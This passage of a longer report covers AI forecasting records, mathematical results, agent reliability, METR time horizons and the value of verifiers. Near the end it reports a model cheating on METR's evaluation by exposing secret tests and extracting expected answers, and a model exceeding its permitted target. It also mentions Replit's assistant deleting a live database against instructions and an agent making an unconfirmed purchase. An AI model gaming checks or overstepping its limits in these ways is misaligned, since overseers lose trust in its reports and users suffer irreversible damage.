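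Carelessness alone does not explain the forecasters' errors. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to a second group, chosen for its good record, and a score of 50.3% was in the top quarter of what that group expected for 2026. The contest's forecasters underestimated how quickly skill would grow but overestimated progress on robustness, which one of the four tests measured by how well software recognises pictures altered to fool it.

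Forecasters improved after this shock. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own prediction for the following summer, and the actual score, 69.6%, was slightly below the middle of his range. Some people adjusted more slowly. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that in the first round of a tournament held in summer 2022, superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024.

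Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 of the 172 questions in this tournament, which had 169 participants. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level | 25% | 7.2% |
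| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvements in language models drove all four results, so the forecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500. The participants weren't pessimistic in general, since they expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across all the questions whose deadlines have passed, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

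Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025, and no model solved the sixth. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, because mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to try them. At the Olympiad a year later, several AI systems got a perfect score.

### Open problems

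Olympiad problems have known answers, so solving them did not guarantee success in research. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the typical respondent expected AI to take more than forty years to choose and prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals.

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 using internal versions of the company's model Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. People working without AI solved seven of the 95 problems in the top 300 that were resolved in 2026, according to *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026).

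djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This counts against the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, since a computer can search for a single exception to a rule.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded about 9% of the time. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. A success rate that would make a taxi worthless can still be useful in mathematics, because mathematicians can discard failed proofs, provided that something catches the errors. A check that accepts or rejects an output before anyone uses it is called a *verifier*, and mathematics has unusually good ones. For 42% of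 the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Nobody has yet turned these discoveries into products. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's batch of results, though he was sure some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. The forty-year forecast from 2016 is also not quite settled, because humans chose most of the problems.

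Still, the results blur Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis. AI companies have now used computing power to produce insights of this kind, at least in a subject where a machine can check the answer.

### Was reasoning training a missing idea?

Go, MATH and the 2026 results all support the view that researchers mostly needed to scale up and refine existing methods. Today's models descend from the transformer, introduced in 2017, and first training them on huge amounts of text is almost as old a practice. The main candidate for a new idea that was also needed is reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024.

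The Chinese company DeepSeek published a version that shows how it works. The trainer gives a language model a problem with a known answer and has it write, say, 16 solutions with all their steps. A program marks each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each solution then gets a score:

(its mark − the average mark) ÷ the standard deviation of the marks

If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right solution scores +1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. The trainer adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring solutions more likely and those in the others less likely, then moves on to new problems. Nobody shows the model how to reason. DeepSeek used this method to raise one model's score on the AIME, a hard American school contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

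There is good evidence that size alone would not have done this. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, which had no reasoning training. It solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model with reasoning training, solved 87.3%.

On the other hand, the underlying techniques already existed. Reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats what earned a reward, goes back decades, and AlphaGo used it. In early 2022 researchers published both a technique for making a language model write out its steps and a method for training it on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. The gains also came gradually. The best MATH score rose 18 points in the year to June 2023, and Steinhardt attributes a large part of that rise to fine-tuning a model on solutions written step by step. DeepSeek matched o1 only four months after OpenAI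 first showed it, which suggests that any well-funded team could have reproduced the method.

The answer depends on when someone made the claim. A person who said in 2020 that larger models would be enough was missing an idea. By the middle of 2022 the main ideas were public, and turning them into reasoning training was development work. By January 2025, when Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, the company was already using reasoning training. His post calls it "the next paradigm", a stronger term than people usually use for a refinement.

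Developments since then are harder to judge because the companies publish little. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its 372 results. The 2026 results may depend on some unpublished discovery, although nobody outside the companies has identified one.

### Forecasts about use

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions with clear outcomes. Forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though that error could be due to chance. Most of the questions fell due before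 ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so the results provide little evidence about the agents that followed.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents did start doing paid programming work that year. By September, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. General-purpose agents that book trips or fill in forms struggled to find users.

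The first half of the forecast came true on time if one profession is enough. The second half did not, unless "companies" means mainly software companies. Because Altman used the word "may", no outcome could strictly have contradicted his forecast, so it deserves little credit for the part that came true.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more definite forecast in March 2025. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he expected AI to be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. The first deadline was September 2025.

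Amodei later said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers, and by Anthropic's own figures it was about right for the company. But most listeners took the forecast to be about code in general, and it failed across the industry. In late October 2025, Google, which builds its own coding models, told investors that AI was generating nearly half its code.

The share of code lines written by AI is a weak measure of the time it saves, even at 90%. A programmer might spend 40% of the day typing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and discussing it with colleagues. If AI takes over 90% of the typing and nothing else changes, it saves 36% of the day.

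### AI 2027

The most detailed dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional leading company automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the scenario's first nine months, and its August follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), adds the first half of 2026.

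| Milestone | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-assistant agents "struggle to get widespread usage" | Mid-2025 | ChatGPT agent launched in July and struggled to find users | Right |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | Mid-2025 | 74.5%, then 81% by the end of the year | Too optimistic |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, in October | Late |
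| That company earning $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | OpenAI, about $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| The leader 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | A lead of 0–2 months among American companies | Wrong |
| AI speeds up coding inside AI companies | Early 2026 | It did, though by less than the scenario shows | Largely right |
| China merges its AI projects and pours resources into chips | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Wrong so far |

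The scenario described the agents well. It predicted they would be "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable", at a time when chief executives were promising that agents would be like new colleagues. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that scores on a test of operating a computer reached the predicted level about a month late, if a revised version of the test is counted as the same test.

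The AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 it raised the estimate to 70–90%. A technology developing at 65% of the forecast pace takes 1 ÷ 0.65 times as long, so these estimates correspond to delay ratios of about 1.5 and 1.1–1.4. American weapons programmes have a similar ratio, of at least 1.26.

The higher figure needs some caution because the group grades its own work, and for the August update it dropped the old test-score predictions, including the SWE-bench one that it had missed badly. It also says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start, which makes it less natural to speak of a single pace. The group says its biggest error was about public attention, which showed no increase in the survey it had chosen as a measure.

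Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which other forecasters made the same mistakes about 2025. Their typical forecast for SWE-bench at the end of the year was 88%, seven points too high, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Prieto found the reverse, so there is no general rule that test scores exceed forecasts while revenue falls short of them.

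*AI 2027*'s most important dates are still ahead. In its scenario, AI matches the best human programmers at a fraction of the cost in March 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts a similar milestone in mid-2027. That milestone is the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One of the update's three forecasters gives it only a 60% chance of happening by January 2030, assuming nothing but technology holds it back.

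### "Straight lines on a graph"

People who look at this record still disagree about what remains to be done. Altman and Amodei think known methods are enough. So does Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He wrote that believing this requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

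Aschenbrenner multiplied two annual trends: about threefold growth in the computing power used to train the best models, and better algorithms that made each unit of computing about three times as useful. The result was about a tenfold improvement each year, or roughly 100,000-fold in the five years to the end of 2027. This was about as large as the improvement from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. He expected further gains from giving models tools and time to think, and thought companies would be able to employ the resulting systems like remote workers.

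His essay makes both technical and political forecasts, and the political ones have done worse. A scorecard also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track in mid-2026, four as still open, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fall behind.

Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that the underlying technology had gone "about as I expected", give or take a year or two, although he wouldn't have predicted that coding in particular would advance so quickly. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That time has now arrived, and there is strong evidence that AI has reached this level in mathematics but much less evidence in most other subjects.

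The mathematics results support this position more than any other evidence does. In June 2025, Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and it did. But the position also requires the same methods to work where no machine can check the answer. Altman's longest-range forecast leaves plenty of time for that. Fortune reports that in September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", and even 3,000 days from then ends in December 2032.

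### An idea still to come

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, thinks enlarging current models will not be enough. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the years since 2020 had been an "age of scaling" and that the field was returning to an "age of research". He mainly complained that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but makes a worse professional than a talented classmate who practises for 100 hours. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to twenty years.

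Sutskever's argument explains how a model could excel at Olympiad problems and still put back a bug it had just removed. It explains the 2026 proofs less well, because open problems have no known solutions to train on. He could reply that proving theorems is one narrow skill, and that AI companies train models on it more than on almost any other.

Patel stresses *continual learning*, which means getting better at a job by doing it. Human workers become useful because they remember corrections and pick up small efficiencies. Vox quotes him as saying there is no "easy way to slot this key capability into these models". He compares today's method to teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner play until the first mistake, then sending them away and giving the next beginner written notes on what went wrong. In 2025 he gave a 50% chance that an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person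 by 2032.

Written notes have since worked better than the comparison suggests, as OpenAI found when it let its models keep them. Video games are a useful test because a player has to learn the game over many hours. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's models finished *Pokémon Red* after several months of play, and in June a newer one finished a remake in about 50 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) judges this close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need. But AI still played the more strategic *Slay the Spire* far worse than a top player, even with software built to help it. Better notes may therefore be enough for many jobs, but no one has yet shown that they can replace a practised expert's judgement.

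Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta and left at the end of 2025 to start a company, goes further. He thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, which he says requires machines that learn how the physical world behaves. One of his arguments was mathematical. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, and can't recover, the probability that an answer of n words is right is:

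(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model makes an average of one permanent error per thousand words, a 1,000-word answer has only a 37% chance of being right. The calculation is correct, but the assumption that errors are permanent has not held up, because models with reasoning training often notice a mistake and go back, and a verifier can reject a bad step. According to Techno | Phil | oSoph, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to several tens of thousands of pages. Even 20,000 pages hold about six million words, and at one permanent error per million words, the same calculation would give such a proof a 0.25% chance of being right.

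LeCun also repeated Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's mistake about the word "pen". In January 2022 he said that no model trained only on text, not even "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions within about a year. His broader claim, about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, is still open, and results in mathematics don't bear on it.

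### Working methods, slow spread

Andrej Karpathy took a middle view in October 2025, telling Patel that this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. He said agents could not yet do an employee's job because they could not learn continually, use a computer well or remember what people told them. He thought these problems were difficult but could be solved in about ten years. He also expected the economy to keep growing at about 2% a year, as it had when computers and mobile phones spread. So he agreed with Sutskever that important pieces were missing, but described supplying them more as gradual work on reliability, like Tesla's on self-driving, than as a wait for a breakthrough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for slow adoption more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*.

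Part of Karpathy's evidence came from a small chatbot program he had just written from scratch. Coding agents had been of little help because they kept misunderstanding his unusual code and adding things he did not want. Within three months he had changed his mind. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself in November to having agents write about 80% in December, which he called the biggest change in his two decades of programming. In February he said that coding agents had basically started working in December.

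Karpathy was a well-informed sceptic who used the tools every day, yet his estimate for programming was out of date in about two months. This doesn't refute his estimate of ten years for agents in general, because programmers can run their code to see whether it works, already keep everything on a computer, and can undo mistakes. Measurements of agents' reliability in other kinds of work show slower progress.

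Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which is faster than this position might suggest. AI has been slower to take on everyday errands. In January 2026, *Planned Obsolescence* gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of producing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. By August, AI had done the mathematics for such a paper, though perhaps not the writing. The author felt that "every component is there" for the party, but could not find a case of anyone having had an agent organise one from start to finish. A wedding with 100 guests was still far out of reach.

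## 2025 to 2026: how reliable agents are and what each further nine costs

An agent can be good at every part of a job and still fail to finish it, because errors compound. Suppose that organising a child's birthday party takes 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If any single mistake spoils the party, the probability of success is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A 100-step job has a 90% chance of success if each step is 99.9% reliable, and a 99% chance if each step is 99.99% reliable. So each step needs about two more nines of reliability than the job as a whole.

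This calculation treats every error as permanent, as does Yann LeCun's argument about long answers. But an agent that orders the wrong cake may notice and change the order, so researchers usually measure how often agents complete whole tasks.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit research organisation. METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

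METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then attempts each task six times, and a program usually scores the results. METR fits a curve relating success to task length and finds the task lengths at which the curve predicts 50% and 80% success.

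A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task is, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. The people in these tests start with no knowledge of the project, as a freelancer would, and every task has a clear goal. For both reasons, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a day of an employee's normal work.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and put the best models' 50% horizon at around 50 minutes. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14½ hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. It soon corrected a calculation error, which lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours.

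METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If Astra's 80% horizon is 5 to 14 times shorter, as it was for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, it would be between three and seven hours.

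The estimates for long tasks are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its task set at the time, and relied on estimates for the rest. But time horizons are clearly getting longer. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only about a 20% chance to more than 40.

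### What a nine costs if the failure rate is constant

METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A simple model can fill the gap. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its probability of completing a task of length t is:

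2^(−t/T)

A task of length T succeeds half the time, one of length 2T a quarter of the time, and so on. For an agent with a horizon of eight hours, the model gives these limits:

| Success rate wanted | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds |

An agent that completes day-long tasks half the time is therefore 99% reliable only on tasks as short as writing an email.

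The formula also gives the cost of a nine. When a task is much shorter than the horizon, the probability of failure is close to 0.69 × t/T. To cut it tenfold on the same task, T has to become ten times longer. Ten is about 2 multiplied by itself 3.3 times, so each nine takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon. METR's estimates of the doubling time turn this into months:

| METR's measurements | Doubling time | Time per nine |
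|---|---|---|
| Models released from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 21 months |
| Models released since 2023 | 131 days | 14 months |
| Models released since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 12 months |

This may explain Andrej Karpathy's march of nines. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, each nine takes the same amount of time. At one nine a year, agents would be improving about twice as fast as Karpathy recalls Tesla's cars improving. Even if the time per nine stays constant, the cost can rise, because AI companies have been spending more on each generation of models.

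### Where the data depart from the model

Under Ord's model, the 50% horizon should always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of about five. The ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5 and about 14 for Opus 4.6 before METR's correction. Agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than Ord's model predicts.

Tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each minute carried the same risk of failure, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task.

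Given this pattern, a company that learned to recognise the tasks GPT-5 always completes could get much better reliability from the same model. But six successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent will always complete a task, since one that succeeds only 61% of the time still has a 5% chance of six straight successes.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. They found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Giving an agent five-minute jobs instead of half-hour ones may also do little to reduce its failures.

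Each further nine takes longer to reach under METR's curve than under Ord's formula. METR's curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. GPT-5's two horizons imply that going from 90% to 99% on the same task takes 4.2 doublings of the horizon, and the first estimates for Opus 4.6 imply 6.5. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 15 to 24 months. The two formulas differ considerably even on short tasks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete 98% of one-hour tasks by Ord's formula, but only 88–95% by METR's curve using those two models' slopes.

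The flatter curve does have an advantage, because success also falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Human success rates have long shown this pattern, and a LessWrong discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, suggests that models roughly caught up with people on this when Claude 4.5 came out.

The pace of improvement is better established than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large equals only about four months of progress. Neither reanalysis can show whether the same pace holds outside METR's tests.

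### Success on tests and success at work

Agents do much worse on the jobs that OpenAI's own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
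|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With a 40-hour horizon, Ord's formula predicts a success rate of about 95% on a three-hour task and 90% on a six-hour one. If three and six hours are typical task lengths, OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of roughly three to four hours, and the March figures imply one and a half to two. The horizon on real work nearly doubled in seven months, about half the pace of METR's tests. At that pace, each further nine of reliability would take around two years.

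The comparison slightly understates how reliable the agents are. It counts a task as a failure even if someone stepped in only to correct one detail. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, these biases would have to be very large to explain the gap between 46% and 95%.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data with forecasts at the 80% level. One extrapolation of METR's results put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index and looks too high beside a measured 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is three to seven hours, the gap for OpenAI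 shrinks to a factor of 15 to 35. That is still very large, and close to the factor of 33 that Naam finds when comparing the same models.

The gap is larger for some kinds of work than for others. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for users. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons also grew exponentially in areas such as self-driving and using a computer's screen. But the horizons for screen-based tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models were bad at reading the screen.

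Judgement is another weak point. For its November update, METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

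### More accurate, but hardly more predictable

An average success rate leaves out much of what users need to know, such as whether an agent will behave the same way when it repeats a task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web and working with files. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks after dropping 24 that contained errors.

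| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Low for all models, and often no better in large models than in small ones |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many still stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Had each agent rate its confidence after finishing | Average confidence became more realistic, but on GAIA it still did not separate successes from failures well |
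| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | Recent models broke far fewer; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Part of this lag comes from how the researchers defined reliability. For each task, they calculate consistency from the share p of runs that succeed:

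(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, and so does an agent that fails in all five. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five, its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the improved agent. The researchers designed the measure this way to separate reliability from ability. Nines measure how often an agent fails, so by that measure the agent has improved. The study therefore shows that people still find it hard to predict when an agent will fail, not that agents fail as often as they used to.

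How many nines an agent needs depends heavily on whether its user can tell when it is wrong. Waymo's cars usually stop and request help when they are stuck, but an agent that sounds just as confident when it is wrong gives its user no signal to step in.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which companies have since replaced. There is some evidence that their successors are safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when the company removed its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. This is the company's own test of one kind of failure, and it provides little evidence about consistency.

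### Is driving a misleading comparison?

Driving may be an unusually bad guide to other work, even though the slow progress of driverless cars makes these results look discouraging. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2023 after losing about a dozen bets. In 2016 he had bet at even odds that driverless ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He then estimated that this would take about two and a half more years, which was nearly right, since Waymo passed ten cities in 2026.

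Christiano thought people were generalizing too much from self-driving cars. Driving depends on staying alert more than most jobs do. Most minutes are easy, but the driver has to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. A programmer can think before acting, run tests and try again, and usually doesn't have to make a long series of split-second decisions without checking them. Christiano therefore saw little reason to expect reliability to hold back the automation of software engineering as much as it had held back self-driving.

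He did learn from his lost bets, in a way that applies to AI generally, that the gap between a "pretty good" system and one that is "actually good enough" was much bigger than it had looked to him from outside. OpenAI's 25% success rate on code for running its models fits this lesson. Tests can stop bad code from reaching users without making an agent able to write good code.

The spread of AI supports the main part of his argument. Coding agents found paying users in 2025, even though the best of them still failed half the time on tasks of a few hours. Like him, Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to programmers reviewing the agents' work before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

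### How much a verifier helps

The value of checking can be calculated. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs and 90% are correct. A verifier accepts all 900 good outputs and also, by mistake, 10% of the 100 bad ones. It has accepted 910 outputs, of which 10 are wrong:

10 ÷ 910 ≈ 1.1%

The verifier has cut the error rate from 10% to about 1%, a gain of almost a full nine. By the estimates above, developers would otherwise need one to two years to improve the agent that much. The benefit is even clearer when errors compound, as in the 100-step birthday party. If a similar verifier catches 90% of the mistakes there, and the agent redoes each step that fails the check, the chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%.

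The result depends mainly on how many bad outputs the verifier accepts:

| Share of bad outputs accepted | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% (no check) | 10% |

A formal proof checker belongs near the top of this table, but ordinary software tests can be much weaker. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. If the tests accepted every good change, they could only have lowered the share of bad ones, so at least half of the agents' changes before testing must have been bad by the maintainers' standards.

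Trying again makes a weak verifier worse. On an ordinary task a second attempt is likely to succeed, so repeating rejected work costs little. But some tasks are beyond an agent, like the third that GPT-5 always failed. Every attempt at such a task is wrong and has a 10% chance of being accepted anyway. After ten attempts, the chance that the verifier has accepted a wrong answer is 65%:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

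These calculations also assume that the agent does not try to exploit the verifier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one case the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. An agent that looks for gaps in a verifier will get far more than 10% of its bad outputs accepted.

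Checking also takes time. If a job takes a person an hour and checking the agent's version takes 15 minutes, the person spends about 20 minutes per job on average, including redoing the 9% that fail the check. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is about 55, so the agent saves almost no time. Computers can often check proofs and code quickly, but someone reviewing a legal opinion or a research plan may have to repeat most of the thinking.

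### When mistakes can't be undone

Whether an error rate of 1.1% is good enough depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose each correct output saves a company $20. Without a verifier, the 900 good outputs save $18,000, so the 100 errors can cost an average of $180 each before the company loses money. With the verifier, only 10 errors get through, and they can cost an average of $1,800 each. Many faulty code changes cost less than $1,800 because a programmer can restore the previous version, but a wrong cancer treatment or a fatal crash costs far more.

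The check also has to come before the action, because even a perfect test run afterwards can't prevent the damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation.

Work can be sorted by how well someone can check it and how easily they can undo mistakes:

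| | Mistakes are easy to undo | Mistakes are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Checks are strong | Formal proofs, code with thorough tests, computer orders like those XCON handled | Chip designs that engineers simulate before manufacture, payments that staff match to an invoice |
| Checks are weak | Research plans, draft reports, designs for new AI tests | Driving, treating sepsis, deleting or sharing customers' data |

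Agents that are right 90% of the time are already useful for proofs and well-tested code. They can also help with chip designs and payments, as long as each design or payment must pass a check before it goes ahead. A person has to read research plans and reports, so the benefit there depends on how long the reading takes. Driving and emergency medicine leave little time to check a decision or correct a mistake, so most of the reliability has to come from the system itself. At one to two years per nine, an agent would take three to six years to go from 90% to 99.99%.

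A single job often includes several of these kinds of work. A coding agent may write code that tests can check, then run an irreversible command on a live database. Companies can reduce this risk without waiting for a better model by keeping backups, letting the agent work on a copy of the database, limiting how much it can spend, or holding each payment for a day so that someone has time to cancel it.

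## 2025 to 2026: fitting agents into organisations, and AI that does the engineering itself

A company adds backups, spending limits and approval steps so that it can use an agent safely. Factory owners had to make much bigger changes when they switched from steam to electricity, and economists often cite that switch when they argue that AI will take decades to raise productivity.

### Electric motors and factory layout

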